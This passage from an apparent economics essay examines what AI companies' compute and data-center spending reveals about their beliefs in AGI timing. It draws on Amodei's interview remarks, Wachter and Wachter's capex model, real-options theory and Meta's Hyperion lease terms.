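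Patel objected that real geniuses would be worth the money at once. If companies such as JPMorgan or Moderna were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research, and he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run them. In newsvendor terms, he was arguing that a company with AGI would never be left with useless compute, so *Co* would be close to zero once AGI arrived. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would gain a company much more than spending $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was spending the trillion. Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

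Amodei's better argument was that if Anthropic bought compute for mid-2027 and AGI arrived in mid-2028, the company would go bankrupt however valuable AGI turned out to be. Patel's objection addresses slow adoption by customers, but not the risk that AGI itself arrives late. Amodei put the chance of AGI arriving within one to three years at only about 50%, far below the 90% that a company with B's costs would need. His caution is therefore consistent with his stated timeline.

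Anthropic's purchases are consistent with both Amodei's stated timeline and a much longer one. Near the end of their exchange, Patel told Amodei that his position would suit someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei said that this was not his view and that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching the trillions before 2030. An observer has to rely on that prediction, rather than on the purchases, to tell which view he holds.

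### What planning for the 10th percentile means

Two months earlier, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Amodei had said that Anthropic wanted to buy enough compute to be "confident even in the 10th percentile scenario", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. He didn't know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the following year, and called this range the "cone of uncertainty".

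The remark sounds like the newsvendor rule with a *Co* of 9, but Anthropic might mean that it buys only the compute it would need in the 10th-percentile scenario, or that it buys as much as it could still pay for in that scenario. Suppose that 10th-percentile revenue is $20 billion and that each dollar of revenue takes 40 cents of compute to serve. Under the first policy, Anthropic would buy $8 billion of compute. Under the second, ignoring its other costs, it could buy $20 billion, enough to serve $50 billion of revenue. A company following the second policy can sound very cautious while building for the top of its range.

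Amodei also said that Anthropic's margins determine how much buffer it has. That statement and the company's later commitments both fit the second policy better. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, close to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Its revenue and cash would therefore cover these payments even if growth stopped. If Anthropic is following the second policy, the size of its contracts depends as much on its margins and savings as on its forecast of demand.

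By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running well above both figures Amodei had mentioned. Anthropic bought short-term compute that quarter partly because it had reserved too little. Its purchases would look the same whether it had forecast too little demand or had forecast correctly and chosen to risk a shortage.

Amodei attributed some other companies' larger commitments to temperament. At the summit he accused unnamed players of "YOLOing" and described a type of person who "just likes big numbers". In February he added that some companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". As a competitor, he has an obvious interest in saying so, but incomplete planning isn't unusual. Van Mieghem (2003), in *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging*, found that commercial capacity-planning software often considered only one demand scenario. A company that plans this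 way never chooses a demand quantile, so an outsider can't infer a probability from its capacity.

### Chips, power and credit

A company may want more compute than it can get. Amodei's first reason for not ordering $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027 was that "it can't be produced". When Patel suggested that Anthropic should at least want that much by 2029, Amodei estimated that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

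When supply is short, spending shows only the minimum that a company wanted. If one company wants 10 gigawatts and another wants 50, but chipmakers and electricity companies can supply each with only 8, both will have 8. The late deliveries that lowered Microsoft's 2026 guidance are a small example. A shortage can also raise spending, because scarce chips cost more and a company may pay more for the same capacity.

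Credit limits affect some companies more than others. Alphabet can pay for data centers out of its advertising profits and can easily borrow against those profits. A young lab can't act on its forecast until it persuades investors to share it, so its spending partly reflects what those investors believe. If a hyperscaler and a lab expect AGI equally soon, the hyperscaler will usually build more.

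Capital spending is outdated as well as incomplete evidence of what executives believe. If a data center takes one to two years to build, much of the spending in 2026 follows from decisions made in 2024 and 2025, before the most recent advances in AI.

### The return a company requires

A discount rate, or hurdle rate, is the annual return that a company requires before it will invest. In textbooks it equals the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders expect. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, compared the two in practice using transcripts of companies' calls with analysts. They collected 7,000 observations of discount rates and perceived costs of capital from 3,000 firms in 20 countries. Discount rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, and the gap was larger at firms with little competition, tight finances or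 unusual risks. Among US firms, the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020.

A gap of that size can noticeably change the belief that an investment implies. Suppose that, if AGI arrives, the $10 billion data center returns its $50 billion five years after the money is spent. A company that requires 8% a year needs an expected payoff of at least $14.7 billion, so it builds if it thinks the chance of AGI is above 29%. A company that requires 13% needs $18.4 billion and builds only if it thinks the chance is above 37%. A company that gave AGI a one-in-three chance would therefore build if it required 8% but not if it required 13%, and an outsider who didn't know its required return could mistake a 13% requirement for doubt about AGI.

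Gormsen and Huber also found that most firms change their discount rates less than once every five years, even though they revise their estimates of the cost of capital much more often. The capex of the five largest spenders is set to more than triple between 2024 and 2026, and an increase that fast is unlikely to have come from lower discount rates. The companies probably came to expect higher returns, unless their boards exempted AI from the usual hurdle rate.

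### Ways to narrow the problem

An observer can learn more from several choices by the same company than from one. Companies A and C both build 10 gigawatts of data centers, but if each also builds warehouses for a business with well-known demand, A will build enough for the median demand forecast and C only enough for the 10th percentile. The observer could then attribute C's small data centers to caution. This works only if the company is equally cautious about both investments. It may not be, because a half-empty warehouse is much less likely to bankrupt its owner than $1 trillion of unused compute.

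Tsakas proposes a more exact method that uses a second uncertain event as a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial in which he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he took. Her bets on whether he got the drug therefore show her true probabilities that he did, both when the bets count only if he recovers and when they count only if he doesn't. Suppose these bets show that she puts the chance he got the drug at 60% if he recovers and 45% if he doesn't. She must then put the chance of recovery at one in three, the only value that makes the overall chance he got the drug 50%. To use this method on a company, an outsider would need to see it bet on something that is related to AGI but doesn't otherwise matter to the company, and companies seldom make such bets.

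Changes over time can help too. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu 2019) shows that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent values from how choices vary when the decision-maker has better or worse information. Similarly, if a company orders more compute straight after an impressive research result, and nothing else has changed, the result probably raised its expectations. But in 2026 Anthropic's revenue multiplied and it sold shares to the public, so it could survive mistakes that would have ruined it a year earlier. It could have signed much larger contracts without becoming more confident about AGI.

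Manski's remedy, asking the people who decide, is the most direct. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2015) uses a quarterly Duke University survey in which chief financial officers of US companies predict their companies' earnings growth and capital spending over the next twelve months. Expected earnings growth explained both planned and actual investment, even with controls for discount rates and for Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. This is good evidence that executives' stated expectations are closely tied to what they later do, at least when they answer a research survey and have little to gain from exaggerating.

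But the finance chiefs' expectations weren't always good forecasts. Gennaioli and colleagues could predict the errors from past profits, which suggests that the chiefs expected recent trends to last longer than they did. The survey also covered only the next twelve months, and a data center can take longer than that to build. A confidential survey of AI companies would need to ask for probabilities several years ahead, for demand and for AGI. If one finance chief called 10 gigawatts their median forecast and another called it their 10th percentile, an outsider could tell company A from company C.

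## How much belief does total AI spending imply, and does it imply a date for AGI?

Outsiders can see most AI spending but not the forecasts behind it. Wachter and Wachter have made the fullest attempt to infer those forecasts from the spending. They calculate that AI capital must have become about 2.7 times as productive for the five largest spenders to break even on what they are buying. That figure measures how far companies think AI has already improved as a business, and it doesn't imply a date for AGI.

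### How the model works

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector, made up of those five companies, and everything else. The output *Y* of each sector depends on its capital *K* and its productivity *z*:

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

Capital has diminishing returns, so doubling *K* alone raises output by only 26%. In most years productivity in the AI sector doesn't change, but on rare occasions it jumps.

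Companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even, with a net present value of zero. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar has to bring in 40 cents a year. If companies doubled their capital while productivity stayed the same, the last dollar would bring in only about 25 cents, which would replace worn-out equipment but leave nothing for investors. If productivity doubled too, it would still bring in 40 cents. The amount of capital companies want is therefore proportional to productivity, and a company that wants 2.7 times as much capital as before must think productivity has risen by the same factor.

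Published estimates of the 15% run from 10% to 25%, but the figure cancels out of the calculation. A higher required return shrinks the capital a company wants before and after the jump by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two stays the same. Two companies that required 8% and 13% would look different to an outsider comparing them with each other, but comparing each with its own past would remove that difference.

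The estimate of 2.7 assumes that the required return has stayed constant since 2023. If it had fallen from 15% to 10%, companies would want 22% more capital even with no gain in productivity. Wachter and Wachter think it rose, if anything, which would make 2.7 an underestimate.

### From $2,452 billion to a factor of 2.7

Because the five companies' capex was flat from 2022 to 2023, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace worn-out capital. If that was a quarter of the total capital stock, the stock was $620 billion. They put total capex for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion (226 + 381 + 755 + 1,090). No company had given formal guidance for 2027, so they estimated that year's figure from signed contracts, leases and recent growth.

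They then suppose that productivity jumped by a factor *J* before 2024 and that the companies caught up at once. The $2,452 billion has to pay for:

- replacing a quarter of the old stock in the first year, which costs 0.25 × 620
- enlarging the stock from 620 to 620*J*, which costs 620 × (*J* − 1)
- replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, which costs 0.75 × 620*J*

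Setting the sum equal to 2,452 and dividing by 620 gives 2452/620 = 1.75*J* − 0.75, so

*J* = (2452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7.

In dollars, about $1.4 trillion goes on replacement and only about $1.05 trillion on growth.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. In the table, the main estimate and the one for slower depreciation are Wachter and Wachter's own, and the other estimates come from putting different numbers into their formulas.

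| Assumption | Implied jump |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.7 |
| Capex in 2027 only matches the $755 billion forecast for 2026 | 2.4 |
| AI capital loses 15% of its value a year, because buildings and power equipment outlast chips | 2.2 |
| The required return fell from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| Companies enlarge their capital year by year as they spend, instead of all at once | 3.5 |
| Half of 2022 capex had nothing to do with AI, and that half hasn't grown since | 4.4 |

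The higher 2026 guidance that companies gave in October raises the main estimate by at most 0.05. None of the alternatives is close to 1. If the companies are investing sensibly, they must think that AI capital is, or soon will be, much more productive than it was in 2023.

That is still a long way from AGI. The AI sector produced only about 3% of US output before the jump, so multiplying it by 2.7 adds roughly 5% to GDP by 2030. This is much more than the ten-year productivity gain of about 0.7% that the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024. But in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares the 5% gain, in annual terms, to the IT boom of the 1990s.

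Wachter and Wachter also model Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times what the AI sector would produce at the end of 2027, and reaching it would take about three more 2.7-fold increases. The companies can break even on everything they buy through 2027 without any of those increases.

### One company at a time

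Five companies that build for the same customers may each expect to win most of them, as contest models predict. Those expectations could not all be correct, so the total would overstate what the companies could jointly expect. To check for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The last column shows the results with 2023 as the starting year.

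| | Capex 2024–2027, $ billions | Jump, starting from 2022 | Jump, starting from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 700 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 441 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Alphabet | 579 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Microsoft | 534 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Oracle | 198 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| All five | 2,452 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Every company's figure is at least 2, so one or two companies don't account for the high total. But the differences between companies are weak evidence of which ones believe most in AI. Oracle's capex was only $5 billion in 2022 and $9 billion in 2023, and starting from the later year cuts its figure from 6.1 to 3.6. A company that enters the cloud business late will show a large jump even if its executives are no more optimistic about AI than others. Amazon's figure is low partly because its 2022 capex included many warehouses.

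### Where the dates in the model come from

Wachter and Wachter do use dates in their scenarios, which suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. That gives a 25% chance of no further jump (the "moderate" scenario), a 50% chance of one ("transformative") and a 25% chance of two ("singularity"). AI would add about 5% to GDP by 2030 in the moderate scenario, about 20% in the transformative one and about 58% in the singularity one.

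The 50% chance each year is an assumption, not an estimate inferred from the spending. The factor of 2.7 comes entirely from capex through 2027, so it would be the same whether the assumed chance were 10% a year, which would make the singularity scenario 1% likely, or 90%, which would make it 81% likely. Wachter said on the call that "nobody knows" and that a coin flip is the best way to represent that uncertainty.

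Wachter and her coauthor chose the two years because many forecasts of rapid AI progress run into the early 2030s, and because such a high probability can't last forever without making the companies infinitely valuable. They cite a survey of AI researchers and a median Metaculus forecast of about 2028 for AGI, which is earlier than the 2033 that RAND reported. So the model took beliefs about AGI dates as inputs. Wachter was relaxed about the timing of the gains, and said on the call that they might come by 2028, 2030 or 2034.

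For the years after 2030, the paper uses a 4% annual chance of a jump, derived from stock prices. Share prices in May 2026 implied that dividends would grow by about 7% a year after inflation, and a 4% chance each year of multiplying productivity by 2.7 produces about that average growth rate. This is a long-run average, so it also can't show which year a jump will come.

The 2.7 may also partly reflect expectations about the future. Wachter and Wachter assume that before 2028 the companies expect no further jump, and acknowledge that the true figure would be lower if they did. In their formula, a probability *p* of a jump *J* next year multiplies the capital a company wants today by (1 − *p* + *p* × *J*^(2/3))^(3/2). Each row of this table would lead a company to want 2.7 times its old capital.

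| Jump that has already happened | Jump that might happen next year | Probability of that jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | None | – |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 50% |
| None | 4.9 | 50% |
| None | 33 | 10% |

Capex alone can't show which row a company belongs in. A company in the top row thinks AI has already become a much better business and needs no opinion about AGI to justify its spending, while one in the bottom row thinks nothing has changed yet and is betting on a small chance of an enormous payoff.

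The estimate also depends on companies investing sensibly, which Wachter called an "a priori assumption". She said it would be a problem for the paper's argument if they were investing just because they wanted to. Wachter and Wachter raise the possibility of a bubble, like the overbuilding of fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, in which managers believe in a jump that hasn't happened. They also give two reasons companies might believe in a jump larger than 2.7. Cautious managers may build less than they think AI justifies, and a company protecting a monopoly may hold back supply to keep prices high.

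### How much the capital has to earn

A simpler method is to leave out productivity and calculate how much the capital has to earn. After the jump, the companies want about $1.67 trillion of capital ($620 billion × 2.69). Each dollar of it has to earn 40 cents a year after operating costs such as electricity and staff, which comes to about $667 billion a year. Of this, $417 billion replaces worn-out capital and $250 billion goes to investors.

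The required return doesn't cancel out here, so using 10% instead of 15% lowers the figure from $667 billion to $584 billion. The $667 billion also includes what the companies' older businesses, such as shopping and advertising, have to earn on the $620 billion of capital they had before the boom. The additional $1.05 trillion needs to earn only about $420 billion a year. But if the capital stock grows year by year as companies spend, it reaches $2.16 trillion by the end of 2027, and the additional earnings required rise to about $617 billion a year.

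The spending through 2027 makes sense if it brings in roughly $420 billion to $620 billion a year from 2028. That income could come from any source, whether better-targeted advertising on Instagram or a machine that could do anyone's job.

### Could anything short of AGI pay for it?

The investor David Cahn, who publishes as dcahn, wrote in the second half of 2025 that "nothing short of AGI will be enough to justify" the investments that companies were proposing for the coming decade. He was referring to data centers that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of power. By his figures, ChatGPT was then bringing in a little over $12 billion a year and Anthropic a little over $5 billion.

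Anthropic and OpenAI together now bring in about $131 billion a year, more than seven times what they did when Cahn was writing. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reported that Anthropic's annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) put it at about $81 billion three months later. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI's quarterly revenue had risen nearly 50%, to $10 billion, and its annual rate at the end of November was about $50 billion. Kahn reports that businesses use Anthropic's models for tasks such as coding and accounting. These customers are paying for help with parts of people's jobs, which doesn't require AGI.

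These sales can't yet pay for building the data centers, however. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026, a total of $12.1 billion, or 74% of its revenue. If both labs spent that share on compute and all of it went to the five hyperscalers, the labs would need about $570 billion in combined revenue to bring the hyperscalers $420 billion, even if running the data centers cost nothing. That is more than four times the labs' current revenue, and reaching it in two years would require revenue to slightly more than double each year.

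Anthropic's revenue grew by about a quarter between July and October, which is fast enough if it continues. OpenAI's didn't grow in October or November, and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The labs also have to be able to afford the compute. Anthropic is close to breaking even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), says OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

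But the labs don't have to supply all the money. Wachter and Wachter list contracts for future sales of $627 billion at Microsoft, $460 billion at Google Cloud and $553 billion at Oracle in early 2026, or $1.64 trillion in total. Some of this is for ordinary software and cloud services, and some comes from the labs, which may not be able to pay if their own sales disappoint. Anthropic alone expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, though part of that will go to suppliers outside the five. An executive who saw these contracts in 2026 could have approved record capex on the assumption that the customers would pay and demand would keep growing for a few years.

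Cahn's argument also depended on which companies were spending. He thought that Microsoft and Amazon were building for the adoption of existing AI, and that only AGI could explain what Oracle, Meta and the data-center company CoreWeave were doing. Yet Amazon and Microsoft account for about half of the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex, so by his reasoning, about half of that spending can be explained without a belief in AGI.

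Oracle is a poor example for a different reason. Wachter and Wachter quote Oracle as saying that, for most of the equipment in its largest AI contracts, customers either pay in advance or supply the chips themselves. Oracle therefore needs little faith in AGI to take on these contracts. Meta fits Cahn's description better because it has no large cloud business that could use its data centers if its own AI projects fail.

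His claim is stronger for the 100 to 250 gigawatts than for what companies have bought. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a gigawatt costs up to $40 billion to build. At $40 billion, a gigawatt has to earn 30% to 40% of its cost each year, depending on how fast the equipment depreciates. That is $12 billion to $16 billion, close to Amodei's figure of $10 billion to $15 billion. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would have to earn $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, and 250 gigawatts $3 trillion to $4 trillion.

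Useful AI could conceivably pay for the smaller figure, 100 gigawatts. A commenter on Cahn's essay put world output at $110 trillion, so a 3% gain from AI agents would be worth $3.3 trillion a year. Suppliers would have to keep 36% to 48% of that to pay for 100 gigawatts, which is a lot to expect when they compete with each other. With a 10% gain, they would need to keep only 11% to 15% for 100 gigawatts, or 27% to 36% for 250. Whether this requires AGI depends on how much of the gain suppliers can keep, and on whether AI that adds 10% to world output already counts as AGI. The 100 and 250 gigawatts were only proposals, so they are weaker evidence of belief than the $2,452 billion.

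*AI in 2026*, Cahn's next forecast, predicted that data centers and AGI would both be delayed but that users would adopt AI faster. Faster adoption would be a reason to keep building even as AGI moves further away.

### Why confidence in scaling has no date

Confidence in today's products can't explain all AI spending. Four-fifths of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went into research and development rather than serving customers, which makes sense only if the company expects its next models to be worth much more than its current ones. That is strong evidence of confidence in scaling, the idea that models improve as compute grows. But a date for AGI also depends on how much compute AGI needs and how quickly companies can supply it.

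Suppose two executives agree that each tenfold increase in compute will produce a model that pays for itself. One thinks AGI will take 100 times today's compute, and the other thinks a million times. If compute grows tenfold every two years, the first expects AGI in four years and the second in twelve. Both will approve the next tenfold increase because they expect the resulting model to pay for itself.

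Chips' short lives make a long forecast even less necessary. Wachter and Wachter's 25% depreciation rate corresponds to a useful life of about four years. Companies use somewhat longer lives in their accounts, six years at Microsoft and Alphabet and five and a half at Meta. Amazon also used six, but in 2025 it shortened the life of some equipment to five because AI was developing so quickly. With a four-year life, chips that start work in 2027 have to earn their cost by the end of 2030, so what AI can do in 2035 doesn't affect whether they were a good purchase. Buildings and power equipment last much longer, but they make up only about a third of a data center's cost, and the owner can fill them with new chips.

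A buyer therefore needs a forecast of demand for the next four years. The date of AGI matters only if it changes that forecast. The table shows three companies that are each considering whether to buy $100 billion of chips. Each requires a 15% return and expects the chips to be worthless after 2030. Additional chips would earn less because each company would serve its best customers first.

| Expected earnings, $ billions | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Value today |
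|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A expects AGI in 2028, with customers adopting it over the next two years | 20 | 25 | 45 | 60 | 100 |
| B expects AGI in 2040, with strong demand until then | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 100 |
| C expects useful AI but never AGI, with competition gradually cutting prices | 45 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The value today is the sum of each year's earnings after dividing them by 1.15 once for every year the company has to wait. All three companies just break even on $100 billion, so each spends that amount. Someone who saw only their capex could not tell a company that expected AGI in two years from one that never expected it. Patel made the same point about a real company, remarking that Amodei's plans would fit a ten-year wait.

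The three match exactly in the table, but real forecasts rarely would. A company that expected AGI in 2028 might well expect higher earnings in 2030 than A does. If A expected to earn $90 billion in 2030 instead of $60 billion, the chips would be worth $117 billion to it, and it would want to buy more of them. But B would also value them at $117 billion if it expected $41 billion a year instead of $35 billion. Heavy spending is some evidence that a company expects AGI soon, because people who expect AGI soon tend to expect strong demand as well. It is better evidence that the company expects strong demand, which it could do for many other reasons.

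The date still matters a lot to A. If AGI slipped from 2028 to 2032 and earnings stayed at $25 billion a year through 2030, A's chips would be worth $67 billion, a third less than it invested. B and C would lose nothing. The three companies would have identical capital spending for the year, even though they are taking very different risks.

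## What does spending in stages, or with a way out, reveal?

Companies usually spend on AI in stages, and many of their contracts let them stop, though the examples so far mostly treat an investment as a single decision to spend everything or nothing. Economists use the term "real option" for the right to make, enlarge, delay or abandon an investment later, by analogy with the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that commits everything today when it could have waited probably expects more than an outsider's simple profit calculation would suggest, while one that has paid only for an early stage may expect much less.

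### What a company gives up by not waiting

If the owner of the earlier $10 billion data center, which earns $50 billion only if AGI arrives, must build this year or never, building is worthwhile when the probability of AGI is above 20%. Suppose the owner can instead wait a year, find out whether AGI is coming, and build only if it is. Waiting gives the owner a probability *p* of a $40 billion profit one year later, which at a 15% discount rate is worth about 34.8*p* today, in billions of dollars. Building now is worth 50*p* − 10, which is more than 34.8*p* only if *p* is above 66%. An owner who gave AGI an even chance would therefore build nothing this year, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that the owner thought AGI was unlikely.

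McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out a general rule for spending that a firm can't undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made the reasoning standard. Investing uses up the option to wait, so a project has to earn enough to cover the value of that option as well as its own cost. A positive net present value is therefore not enough. In the version given by McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, the firm should invest once the project's value reaches

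*V*\* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1), where

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √[((*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½)² + 2*r*/*σ*²].

*I* is the cost of the investment and *r* is the risk-free interest rate. The volatility *σ* measures how much the project's value swings from year to year, and *δ* is the share of that value the firm gives up for each year it waits. As long as *δ* is above zero, *b* is a finite number above 1, so *V*\* is higher than *I*. The table uses McDonald's interest rate of 8%. The last row applies the formula to a more volatile project than any of McDonald's examples.

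| Volatility (*σ*) | Yearly cost of waiting (*δ*) | Invest when the project is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 1.32 times its cost |
| 30% | 12% | 1.63 times its cost |
| 30% | 5% | 2.96 times its cost |
| 40% | 12% | 2.00 times its cost |
| 60% | 12% | 2.94 times its cost |

McDonald and Siegel also found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. For the $10 billion data center, this rule would raise the required probability of AGI from 20% to 40%. That is lower than the example's 66% because their formula assumes that news arrives gradually, whereas the owner in the example learns everything within a year.

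Few managers calculate *V*\*, but McDonald found that cruder rules can do nearly as well. Requiring a 20% return, or a value of 1.5 times the cost, usually captured at least half of the option's value and often as much as 90%. Companies' high hurdle rates may therefore be an informal allowance for the value of waiting rather than a sign of pessimism. McDonald's results also limit how precisely anyone can infer a belief from the timing of an investment. In the second row of the table, a firm that invests when the project's value is anywhere between 1.35 and 2.12 times its cost still gets at least 90% of the option's value, so two sensible firms with the same forecast could invest years apart.

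### Paying for the right to decide later

A company can also buy an option. Suppose it pays 10 now for the right to buy an asset for 100 next year, and the asset will be worth 400 if AGI has arrived and nothing if it hasn't. If AGI arrives, the company buys the asset and gains 300, less the 10 it paid for the option. Otherwise it doesn't buy, and loses only the 10. Ignoring interest, the option is worth buying if 300*p* > 10, where *p* is the probability that AGI arrives by next year, so *p* must be above 3.3%. If the company had to commit the full 110 today, it would need 400*p* > 110, or a probability above 27.5%.

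The threshold is low only because the company learns whether AGI is coming before it makes the second payment. If it learned nothing during the year, it would need a probability of 27.5% either way. Suppose instead that it gets a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not AGI is coming, and pays the 100 only if the forecast is favourable. Buying the right then gives it a 0.8*p* chance of gaining 300 and a 0.2(1 − *p*) chance of losing 100, so it should buy if *p* is above about 11.5%.

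A company that gave AGI a 5% chance and one that gave it a 60% chance would both buy the original option, so an observer could infer very little from the purchase except that the company considers AGI possible. The second payment is better evidence. By then the company can't recover the first 10, so paying another 100 makes sense only if it thinks the probability is above 25%.

### From land to chips

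Building a data center requires a series of such payments. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), gives estimates of about 70% to 80% for the share of the cost that goes on chips and other computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $30 billion out of $44 billion, or 68%. For this equipment, the table uses 70% of $38 billion. Its figure for power equipment is based on cost shares estimated by the research firm Bernstein and reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

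| Stage | Rough cost per gigawatt | When the company commits | If the plan changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Under $1 billion | First, sometimes years before opening | It can sell the land, which doesn't wear out |
| Grid connection and power equipment | $6 billion | Often two years or more before opening | Other developers want scarce equipment and powered sites |
| Building and cooling | $5 billion | During roughly two years of construction | It can lease or sell to another cloud company, but has few buyers outside the industry |
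| Chips, servers and networking | $27 billion | Last, unless it has ordered far ahead | It can rent them out while compute is scarce, but they lose value within a few years |

Land is a small part of the total. At the end of March 2026, it made up $3.7 billion of Meta's $256 billion of property and equipment, before depreciation (Meta, 2026). Power costs more and takes longer to arrange. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and sometimes five. Gas turbines take five to seven years, and the shortage may last, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026). Power companies also have reasons to delay building plants, because forecasts of data-center demand are uncertain and each new plant lowers the price that existing plants receive. An AI company that might want a gigawatt in 2030 therefore has to secure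 the power long before it knows whether it will need it.

Some companies reserve far more power than they will use. Crosier and colleagues cite a count of roughly 100 gigawatts of planned data-center capacity in Texas, but in 2025 the state's grid operator forecast only 33 gigawatts of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency data centers by 2031. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centers' requests for power "vanish" once developers have to pay. When a request costs almost nothing, nearly any developer would make one to keep the option of building, so the total of planned gigawatts greatly exaggerates what companies expect to need.

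Suppose a data center site costs $11 billion, and its owner could recover half of that by selling. The chips cost another $27 billion and have no resale value. The finished data center will earn $60 billion if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak. If the owner will learn which before buying the chips, starting construction makes sense at any probability of strong demand above 20%. If the owner still doesn't know when the site is ready, buying the chips makes sense only above about 50%. Committing the whole $38 billion at the start makes sense only above about 60%. A half-finished building is therefore much weaker evidence of confidence in strong demand than a building full of chips. The gap is smaller than in the example of paying 10 and then 100, because the early stages of a data center cost more than a quarter of the total.

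Cancelling an early stage is also weak evidence of doubt. Microsoft paused some early-stage projects in 2025 but still spent far more that year than in 2024.

Buying chips is the least reversible stage because they lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years, but $7 billion if it lasts seven. A company can avoid part of this loss by buying chips at the last moment, but not every company can wait that long. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with chip designers could fix delivery dates in advance, leaving chips in warehouses if the power isn't ready. In March 2026 Meta had $238 billion of non-cancelable commitments, mostly for outside cloud capacity, servers and other infrastructure. Once a company has signed an order like that, it can no longer decide separately whether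 to buy the chips.

### Meta's Hyperion lease

Meta is building its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in stages, with a way out. The campus began as a $10 billion project in December 2024, according to Fortune's *Meta expands its already massive Louisiana data center project* (2026). By July 2026 the planned investment had passed $50 billion, according to Deutscher's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026). The two totals may not cover the same things, but Meta clearly enlarged the project in steps instead of committing to its full size at the start.

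In October 2025 Meta put the campus into a joint venture owned 80% by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages and 20% by Meta. Meta (2025) announced a development cost of about $27 billion, which covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections but not chips. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction and received about $3 billion back, so a partly built site can be worth a lot of money while investors are keen.

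Meta will rent the campus from the venture. Its first-quarter report for 2026 gives the main terms:

- The leases begin in 2029 and run for four years, with about $12.3 billion of rent in total.
- Meta can renew them for up to 20 years altogether.
- If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it has to make up any shortfall between the campus's market value and a guaranteed value. The guarantee starts at about $28 billion, falls over time and covers the first 16 years.

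Four years is unusually short for a hyperscale data center lease. Bisnow reports that these leases typically run for at least ten, and that Meta's leaders like this kind of financing because they are unsure how much compute they will need in the long run. The bonds behind the campus run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), so the lenders needed some protection in case Meta left early, which the guarantee provided. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee set off a bidding war to fund the project.

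Meta's cost of leaving depends on what the campus is worth to someone else. The table assumes that Meta gives up every lease after the first four years, the conditions are met, and the guarantee is still $28 billion. Meta would pay less if the guarantee had fallen by then. The figures exclude any loss on Meta's 20% stake.

| Market value of the campus | Rent for four years | Payment under the guarantee | Total |
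|---|---|---|---|
| $28 billion or more | $12.3 billion | None | $12.3 billion |
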